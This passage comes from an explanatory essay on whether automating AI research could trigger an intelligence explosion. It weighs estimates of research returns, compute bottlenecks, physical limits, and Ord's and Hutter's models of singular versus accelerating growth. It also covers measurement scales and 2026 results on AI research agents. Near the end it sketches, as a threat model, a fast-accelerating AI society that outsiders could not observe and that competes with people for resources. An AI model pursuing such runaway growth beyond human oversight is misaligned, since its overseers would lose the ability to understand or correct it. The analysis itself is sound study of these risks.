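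Both halves of the comparison are hard to measure. Estimating the number of researchers from papers on language processing leaves out people elsewhere in AI whose ideas the field borrowed. A headcount also treats a newly hired graduate and a leading scientist as the same amount of labour. If the true effort grew faster than the count, the estimate of *r* is too high.

A deeper problem with treating researchers as interchangeable is that the standard equation then implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds it implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.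 An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because AI must be able to do the hardest research tasks and there must be enough computing power to run many copies of it.

Tadepalli's estimate for capability is high, at 3.45, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew random values for every input to reflect its uncertainty, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on it would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

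The 49% figure reflects how little we can learn from the data under this model, and is not the chance of a real explosion. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments and training, which could make an explosion less likely. It also assumes a fixed number of human researchers and computers, although companies would probably keep buying computers.

In a note on their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two researchers at METR (2026) say the least certain link in the loop is how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Historical estimates of *r* are little help in estimating this effect, because they are based on what happened when laboratories added more people of roughly the same ability.

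### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an explosion. He argues that research gets harder over time because the easy discoveries are made first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

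The equation already accounts for all of this through β. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models, but thinks even a small rate of decline becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of improvement. In the equation, the decline becomes severe only if *r* is below 1, because above 1 the extra labour compounds faster than the difficulty.

The chip example favours the defenders. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort, or just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an *r* of about 5. A feedback loop with the same returns would therefore have accelerated even though ideas got much harder to find.

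Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it, and notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and protein folding. This slow growth would not matter if AI researchers only became more numerous, since doubling efficiency would still double the number of copies that can run. But Tadepalli uses the example of the first-year students to ask whether more copies can replace better ones.

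The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it has needed more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone do not settle whether an explosion will happen, because costs rose in the chip industry as well. An explosion becomes unlikely if spending has to double more often than software does. Their evidence does weaken the case for expecting an explosion simply because progress has accelerated, since the acceleration may only reflect higher spending by companies.

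The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like *r*, the current value would be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the interval that GovAI cites. Naam stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

Naam's evidence includes how much research AI can do alone. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models completed, without human intervention, 86% of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas public benchmarks suggested they could do so on tasks of about four hours. These results show that *L* = *CA* did not yet hold in the summer of 2026, because people were still supplying essential labour. They are more relevant to when full automation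 might come than to what *r* would be afterwards. They may also have become outdated quickly, since GovAI says OpenAI reported by September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal mathematics and parts of computer science. Much of AI research can be checked this way. As Dong notes, researchers can run code immediately and get results quickly, with far less waiting for physical processes than in chemistry or manufacturing. But nobody can quickly check whether a research programme was worth starting, and Naam is most sceptical about AI's ability to make that kind of judgement.

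Diminishing returns within AI software might also matter less if other fields improve along with it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which a discovery in one raises productivity in the others. Suppose there are two identical fields, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own technology level raised to the power −0.2 times the other's raised to the power 0.3. Either field would slow down if the other stood still. When they advance together, the exponents add up to 0.1, so both accelerate.

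In their model, AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research, which produces better AI. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. That is much slower than the central row of the table, but the condition for explosive growth is easier to meet because software does not need an *r* above 1 by itself.

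### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's second objection is that any process runs only as fast as its slowest part allows. If a company speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the process gets at most ten times faster. The same would apply to research if AI took over nine-tenths of it and people still had to do the remaining tenth at the old pace.

The limit is less strict when people can switch tasks. Researchers who no longer write code can all move to the tasks that AI cannot do. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and automating 90% of them raises the ceiling to ten times the old pace, as Thorstad calculates. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is more than 300 times the old pace, and it keeps rising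 as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Computing power is harder to work around, because no researcher, human or artificial, can replace it by working harder. An AI researcher may quickly come up with a hundred ideas, but finding out which of them work often means training a model. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, treats this as the best objection to his own report with Eth.

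How much it matters depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), conclude that an explosion requires the two to be good substitutes, and also requires AI to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the two inputs count equally in research and computing power stays fixed:

- If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double the pace of research.
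- If it is 1, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times faster, and there is no ceiling.
- If it is above 1, labour alone can in time do nearly all the work.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate *r* for the middle case using data on AI laboratories. In logarithmic units, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year (a tripling), staff by 0.85 and computing power by 1.3. The usual method divides software growth by staff growth, which makes *r* about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill attribute two-thirds of research output to computing power. Labour and computing power together then grew by about 1.15 a year, so *r* for the two combined is 0.96, and labour's one-third share of that is 0.32. They conclude that allowing for computing power cuts the returns to about a third and puts them below 1.

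Eth and Davidson's reply, according to Forethought's summary of their report, is that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If so, better software increases both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that a fixed set of computers can run. If it increased both equally, *r* with Ho and Whitfill's numbers would return to 0.96. If the gain for experiments were half as large as the gain for labour, *r* would be about 0.64.

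So the reply answers most of the objection but leaves the loop slightly too weak. The shortfall is much smaller than the uncertainty, since an error of 5% in the growth rate of software would remove it. The reply is weakest where an idea works only on the largest models, because experiments on small models may then mislead researchers. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, and claim only that there are plausible ways around them.

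Experience at the laboratories doesn't yet settle this. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but Anthropic was rapidly buying computing power, while the equation holds computing power fixed. In a note on its economic paper, METR lists possible shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A long and rapid acceleration therefore remains possible, but this evidence falls well short of showing that one would happen.

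### Physical limits

Thorstad's third objection is that fast growth ends when it meets physical constraints. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push more energy through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad's examples all concern hardware, but the equation describes only better software running on existing computers. The examples would apply directly to an explosion that also improved chips. Software has limits too, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation, and Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

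Defenders accept that there is a limit. GovAI's paper predicts that ε will eventually turn negative, and Ord compares explosive growth with the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. The disagreement is about how far away the limit is. The last column of the table shows how much software would have to improve for progress to become ten times as fast. With *r* at 2.094, an eightfold gain is enough, so only a very close limit would prevent the speedup. With *r* at 1.386, the gain has to be about 370-fold, which is three years' worth of progress at the starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. With *r* at 1.2, it has to be about 90,000-fold, or six years' worth. So a distant limit matters little if returns are high, but it might stop an explosion that was only just able to sustain itself.

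### How much evidence an explosion needs

Thorstad also argues that the burden of proof lies with the defenders, because it is an extraordinary claim that growth would be sustained over many orders of magnitude. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by observing that Alan Turing, with only somewhat more design ability than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before the easiest improvements had been made, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

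The estimates of *r* are much better evidence than the story about Turing, but they have a similar weakness. They come from a limited period of human research, while the central forecast depends on the same returns continuing through a 370-fold gain, with a completely different kind of researcher.

Thorstad disputes the claim that intelligence will rise until humans are as far behind as mice are behind us. GovAI's paper argues for a more modest claim, that years of progress might take place within months. This is easier to support because it requires *r* to stay above 1 for a much shorter time. Existing estimates make it a serious possibility but don't show that it is likely.

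Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of the same historical data will not settle the argument, so they propose experiments. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less the teams with small budgets discover. It could also test how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data, and whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress as the rest, the strongest objection to a software explosion would be much weaker.

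## Why faster progress need not mean runaway growth

In the standard equation, progress that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity in a finite time, and so would every explosion simulated in Tadepalli's model. GovAI's paper gives two reasons why this cannot happen in reality: researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited.

In an August 2026 paper, Ord showed that progress can accelerate forever without ever becoming infinite. The standard equation leaves out this possibility because it treats super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve, as the same thing as singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that explosive growth is more likely to take the non-singular form. The paper is the most exact version of the objection that the word "explosion" covers several different processes.

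### When growth reaches infinity

Where the standard equation has a power of *A*, the level of AI capability, Ord allows any function:

Ȧ = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed at which capability rises once it has reached level *A*. A small gain of d*A* therefore takes a time of d*A*/f(A), just as a short walk takes its distance divided by the walker's speed. Adding up these times for every step from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

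t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral has a finite value, capability passes every level before the date t*, so growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the integral grows without limit, capability can still reach any level as long as f(A) stays above zero, but it does not become infinite in finite time.

With f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite. With f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach level A is log log A − log log A₀. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly, but it has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The table compares the two with exponential growth, starting all three at 2 and setting the constants so that the first doubling takes a year.

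| Years | f proportional to A | f proportional to A log A | f proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.99 | 7.9 | 15.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | Infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. In the A log A column, the doublings also get shorter, from 12 months to 7 to 5 to 4, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into any finite time. Capability in that column squares every year, which is called double-exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

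Rising growth rates therefore do not show that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. After two years, it would be about 80 million times its starting value, but it would remain finite at every later date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the same border much earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) assumes that humans add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace and that computers add to it in proportion to their power. Knowledge then grows exponentially if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches infinity in a finite time if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised that such a modest change was enough to produce this result.

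Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then looked for the exact boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that does not. Raising *A* to any power above 1 produces a singularity, but it comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. In Moravec's units, it comes after 1 unit of time with an exponent of 2 and after 100 with an exponent of 1.01. Multiplying *A* by (1 + log *A*) gives double-exponential growth with no singularity, but squaring that factor produces one.

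The zone between exponential and singular growth is therefore very narrow in these continuous models. Ord describes one way AI research might fall into it. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*. Kurzweil also preferred this form, since he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord accepts that diminishing returns could easily push growth out of the zone, and says that without a further argument the zone would be only of minor interest.

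### Improvements come in rounds

Another argument is that improvements take time to feed back into research. Real feedback loops move in steps, whereas a continuous equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl of feedback grows in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the howl well. According to GovAI's paper, a leading company's training run can take three months or more, so the steps in AI research can be far longer.

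Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds A² to the current capability, A. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 by the end of the year. If improvement were continuous, the same rule would take capability to infinity in a finite time. With rounds, capability stays finite, because only four rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true if each round added e^A, which grows much faster than A².

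The doubling time is misleading here. In the first round, capability triples in three months, a doubling time of about 58 days. By the fourth round, the doubling time is about 8 days, and it keeps falling towards zero. This shows that growth is accelerating, but the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, stays at three months throughout. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls too.

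Real generation times might fall as AI speeds up research, so Ord lets every round have its own length and its own gain. The main theorem is then:

*Growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.*

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability can never rise above the starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. Capability can therefore grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not. Together, these two conditions are also sufficient. If the generation times add up to four years, for example, all the rounds finish within four years. If the improvements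 also have no finite total, then for any given level, some round takes capability past it within those four years.

Ord calls the condition on times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the condition on improvements the boundlessness condition. Extra success on one cannot make up for failure on the other, as two of Ord's examples show:

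- In the first process, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months and multiplies capability by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability is a number with 620 digits after just over two months. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so there is no singularity.
- In the second process, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n*. These times do have a finite total, of about 100 months, and the improvements do not, so this process is singular. Yet after five years capability has risen by only about 91.

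"Singular" therefore describes where a curve is heading, not how fast it is rising now. True singular growth would also be hard to achieve. By the end of the fifth year, the second process has gone through roughly 10^39 rounds, and each new round lasts far less time than light takes to cross an atomic nucleus.

### Putting a floor under the generation time

The best-known example of a shrinking generation time goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the halving takes two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial researchers, who shorten the next halving. The equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if annual spending would initially buy a machine equal to the whole human computer-science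 community, after 11.1 years if spending is a tenth of that, and after 21.5 years if it is a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down.

Ord uses a simpler version, Chalmers's speed explosion, in which computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years and speed grows without limit, so the process meets both conditions and reaches a singularity at year 4.

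Yudkowsky proposed this version on an internet mailing list long before Chalmers did, in a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1996) quoted in a reply. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) said that it illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

Suppose no round can be shorter than some minimum, because making chips or training models takes time. The table shows how this changes the example.

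| Shortest possible round | Computer speed at year 4 (start = 1) | Growth during the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 32 | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 16 | 4-fold |

If each doubling of speed takes at least three months, the first 3.75 years are unchanged. After that, speed keeps doubling every three months instead of at ever shorter intervals. It never becomes infinite, but it doubles eight times as often as it did at the start.

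Once a process reaches its minimum generation time, its growth depends on how much each round adds. If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. If that factor keeps increasing, as in the sequence 6, 42, 1,806, growth remains super-exponential. If each round adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but growth can still accelerate.

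Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops are already very short. For example, an AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and organises its work) in seconds. But Ord argues that a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so an agent that kept redesigning it would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model improved too. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

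Companies may find ways to shorten the slower loops. GovAI's paper suggests that they could keep improving the same model after its main training, or make training efficient enough to reach a given level sooner. It finds no direct evidence of how much these slower loops would hold progress back. That evidence isn't needed to rule out infinite progress, since even a minimum generation time of one second would prevent it. But the length of the minimum matters in practice, because three months might slow progress noticeably and one second hardly would. To learn what an explosion would be like, one would need to know the actual generation times, which Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report.

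### The effect of a fixed delay

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 by a different route. They kept the standard equation but assumed that software improvements only add to the research workforce after a deployment delay, *D*:

Ȧ(t) = c A(t)^(1−β) × [k A(t−D)]^λ

The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software, while the amount of AI labour depends on the software that existed *D* months ago, with the constant *k* converting software quality into labour. In this model, any fixed delay, however short, provably prevents capability from reaching infinity, whatever the value of the returns ratio *r*.

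The proof uses the substitution B = A^β, which turns the equation into

Ḃ(t) = C × B(t−D)^r

where *C* is a constant. Take a delay of three months. During the first three months, the right-hand side depends only on values of *B* from before the start, which are finite, so *B* rises by a finite amount. During the next three months, it depends only on the values from the first three, which are now known to be finite. The same reasoning covers every later period, so there is no date at which *B* becomes infinite.

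If *r* is above 1, growth is still super-exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by *r* during each delay. With *r* at 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so capability is squared in that time. This is the same double-exponential growth as in the A log A example, but it no longer depends on a narrow choice of equation.

A delay can also make growth much slower as early as the first year. Without one, the central estimates imply a 26-fold gain in the first year and an infinite gain before the end of month 17. With a three-month delay, and no software progress in the three months before the start, solving the equation numerically gives a gain of about 5-fold after a year and 13-fold after 18 months. Some of the difference comes from assuming no progress before the start.

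The result depends on where Li and colleagues put the delay. They point out that it would not cover a system that also had an instantaneous feedback channel. The result also assumes that the delay is constant, and Ord notes that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Li and colleagues proved that a version of the model in which ideas arrive at random never reaches infinity either, but they did not prove that it follows the same long-run growth law.

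### Four phases, and where growth might stop

Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion might plausibly go through the following phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research, so generation times shrink. The growth rate keeps rising, which makes this phase super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
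4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum doubling time follows this pattern. The doubling time falls from two years to three months during the first four years, after which computers become 16 times as fast every year. If they could never become more than about a million times as fast as at the start, their speed could double only 20 times, and growth would level off around year 8.

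The pace changes several times, which doesn't fit the single-event view, and people could reasonably disagree about which phase to call the intelligence explosion. The growth rate rises only in the second phase, but most of the gain may come in the third, when growth is exponential at a constant rate. Someone who extended the trend from the second phase would wrongly predict a singularity.

The phases are a theoretical sketch, and nobody has data from the later ones. The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't try to prove. The fourth phase is the safest prediction, but there are several different limits at which growth might stop:

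- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- *Resources.* A system with the best possible design could still do more with more energy and matter. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, and spreading to the others would be slow.
- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
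- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power.
- *Training data.* Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a particular context, so an otherwise very capable system might never learn it.
- *The starting system.* Flaws in the first AI, or the strain of managing an increasingly complex one, might stop progress well before any of these limits.

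An intelligence explosion that ended because it ran out of training data would leave a system that was perhaps brilliant at mathematics but poor at tasks that people learn through experience. This is very different from the perfectly rational or all-knowing system that people sometimes picture because they assume an explosion would continue to the first of these limits. Different explosions could also end at different levels.

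A defender can answer that some of these limits are temporary. Solomonoff observed that computing costs had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. AI researchers might likewise replace silicon chips or neural networks when these stop improving. But Solomonoff admitted that confidence in undiscovered technologies is a matter of faith based on past performance.

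### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

Even without runaway growth, progress could be fast enough to cause concern. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast, but the feedback loop added no further acceleration. As Ord points out, each calendar year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would now double every two weeks and improve about 100-million-fold in a year, though its growth would still be exponential.

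Returns too low for an explosion would not make such a speed-up harmless. Suppose full automation makes progress ten times as fast overnight, and *r* is 0.727, the low end of the interval from the previous section. Progress then slows from the first day and returns to its old pace after about 21 months. But the first year alone brings as much progress as about three and a half years at the old pace.

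Ord gives several reasons why speed is dangerous in itself. Faster research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, because companies still need time to deliberate and societies need time to understand what is happening. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. The leading developer would also pull further ahead. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

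AI could speed up protective work as well. According to GovAI's paper, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI in cybersecurity, while defence is likely to be slower than attack in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

Solomonoff had the same worry in 1985. Even after setting aside the infinite result, he thought a scientific community 100 times as large as the existing one was very likely within those 11 years. He asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, space travel, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, all arriving in a single year.

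An argument that singular growth is impossible does little to answer safety concerns. Some of the restrictions Ord mentions, such as a limit on how much capability may rise each month, would apply whether progress was singular, super-exponential or ten times as fast as before.

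## Which abilities would grow, and on what scale

The growth equations treat AI capability as a single number, *A*. Real AI systems have many abilities, and the single-event view assumes that all the important ones would rise together. Chalmers made the narrower claim that an explosion would raise the abilities linked to designing AI. Testing either claim requires measuring ability, which is harder than the equations imply. Even in chess, whether progress is accelerating depends on how one measures playing strength.

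### Linear or exponential chess

Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the odds that one will beat the other, and every extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, reaching ten to one after four years, 100 to one after eight and 1,000 to one after twelve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, and finds it unclear whether Elo or strength describes progress better.

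Thorstad argues from the linear gains in chess Elo ratings, but the same gains are exponential in the odds of winning. This weakens the argument, because calling the progress either linear or exponential requires a reason to prefer the corresponding scale.

Scoring each system by the date it appeared would turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. Nobody would want to use that scale, but "accelerating" means little until people agree on a better one.

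Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the choice of scale. If human researchers would take ten years to get from one system to a better one, and AI researchers make the same improvement in one year, progress is ten times as fast on any scale. But companies usually compare recent progress with older progress, which happened lower on the scale. METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents as much progress at the top as further down.

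### What survives a change of scale

The table takes two kinds of growth from the previous section and shows each beside its logarithm (to base 2).

| Years | Double-exponential growth | Its logarithm | Singular growth | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 8 | 3 |
| 1.99 | 15.7 | 3.97 | 400 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
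| 3 | 256 | 8 | – | – |

Double-exponential growth is super-exponential, but its logarithm doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Someone who measured the logarithm would therefore conclude that the growth was not super-exponential.

If a number passes every limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm, so growth that is singular on an ordinary scale is also singular on a logarithmic one. This holds even though the logarithm can still be as low as 8.6 with less than four days to go. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Growth that is singular by one measure is therefore singular by any similar measure.

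This agreement covers only the kind of growth that a minimum generation time rules out. For explosions that might happen, the name for the growth depends on the scale used to measure it.

### When an infinite score means 100%

With other pairs of measures, one goes to infinity while the other stays finite. Suppose an AI system makes one decision a minute, and its accuracy starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. After ten months, its accuracy would reach 100%. Over the same period, its mean time between failures, which is how long it runs on average before making a mistake, would go from ten minutes to infinity.

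| Month | Accuracy | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 99% | 100 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the same kind of curve as singular growth in the standard equation. But the only change in month 10 is that the system stops making mistakes at this kind of task. Ord, who gives the example without these numbers, calls this a coordinate singularity. The term comes from physics, where the first equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

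METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of general AI ability, behaves similarly. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. For example, a system with a 1% chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work has a 50% chance of completing a 69-hour task. If the hourly risk falls to 0.1%, the 50% time horizon rises to 693 hours, and at zero risk it becomes infinite.

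A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or need huge amounts of data to learn a new skill. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also thinks longer horizons are unlikely to make generation times shrink rapidly, because a horizon measures the length of the tasks rather than how fast the system does them. The tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours at most, and METR says the current version of the test can't estimate horizons beyond that.

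The time horizon can show large differences between systems with similar accuracy. A working year is about 2,000 hours. A system with a 1% risk of failure per hour has almost no chance of finishing a year-long project, while one with a 0.01% risk has a chance of about 82%. Only the second could take over a researcher's project, even though their hourly accuracy differs by less than one percentage point.

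The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a chess version of the same puzzle in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily towards it, the program's score on a different scale, 1/(1 − *I*), goes to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because the step from almost perfect to perfect play is tiny.

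Hutter also uses a general measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all the tasks a computer could set, giving simpler tasks more weight. This measure has a maximum, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow forever. The maximum rules out an explosion only if people are already close to it, which Hutter doubts but cannot exclude. He adds that a tiny lead near the maximum might still decide which agent survives or gains power.

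### Faster thinking and better thinking

Like Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion, in which computing power soars, from an intelligence explosion. More speed need not bring more intelligence. Noughts and crosses, for example, has a perfect strategy that a computer a million times faster cannot improve on. Speed helps in more complex settings, because an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't can consider each decision for longer. But if both speed up together, the agent's decisions don't change.

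Hutter then imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If the whole simulated world speeds up evenly, the minds inside notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into adding more minds, none of them becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant, but Hutter sees no guarantee of this.

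People outside the society would see it speed up. For a while they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. If the society also kept turning more matter into computers, outsiders would have the more urgent problem of competing with it for resources. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside.

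His conclusion depends on the software minds having little contact with outsiders. But companies build AI to produce results people can use, and people can sometimes check a result without following the thinking behind it. For example, a simple program can confirm every step of a proof that no human could have found. Outsiders could recognise superhuman ability where such checks exist, but would have much more trouble elsewhere.

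### Uneven progress in 2026

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a 2026 audit of research on self-improving AI, separates verifiable domains from open ones. A domain is verifiable if tests, exact answers, simulators or labels determine whether an output is correct, and open if people or AI models have to judge at least some of the outputs.

The most striking AI results of 2026 came from domains where answers can be checked. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report updated in the autumn, lists several. AI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can become infinite in finite time when an outside force is added. It also produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve. Many results in computer science had relied on that assumption. OpenAI's refutation came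 with a machine-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

AI did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers on AI. They gave each paper's research question, but not its findings, to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

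The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' research judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

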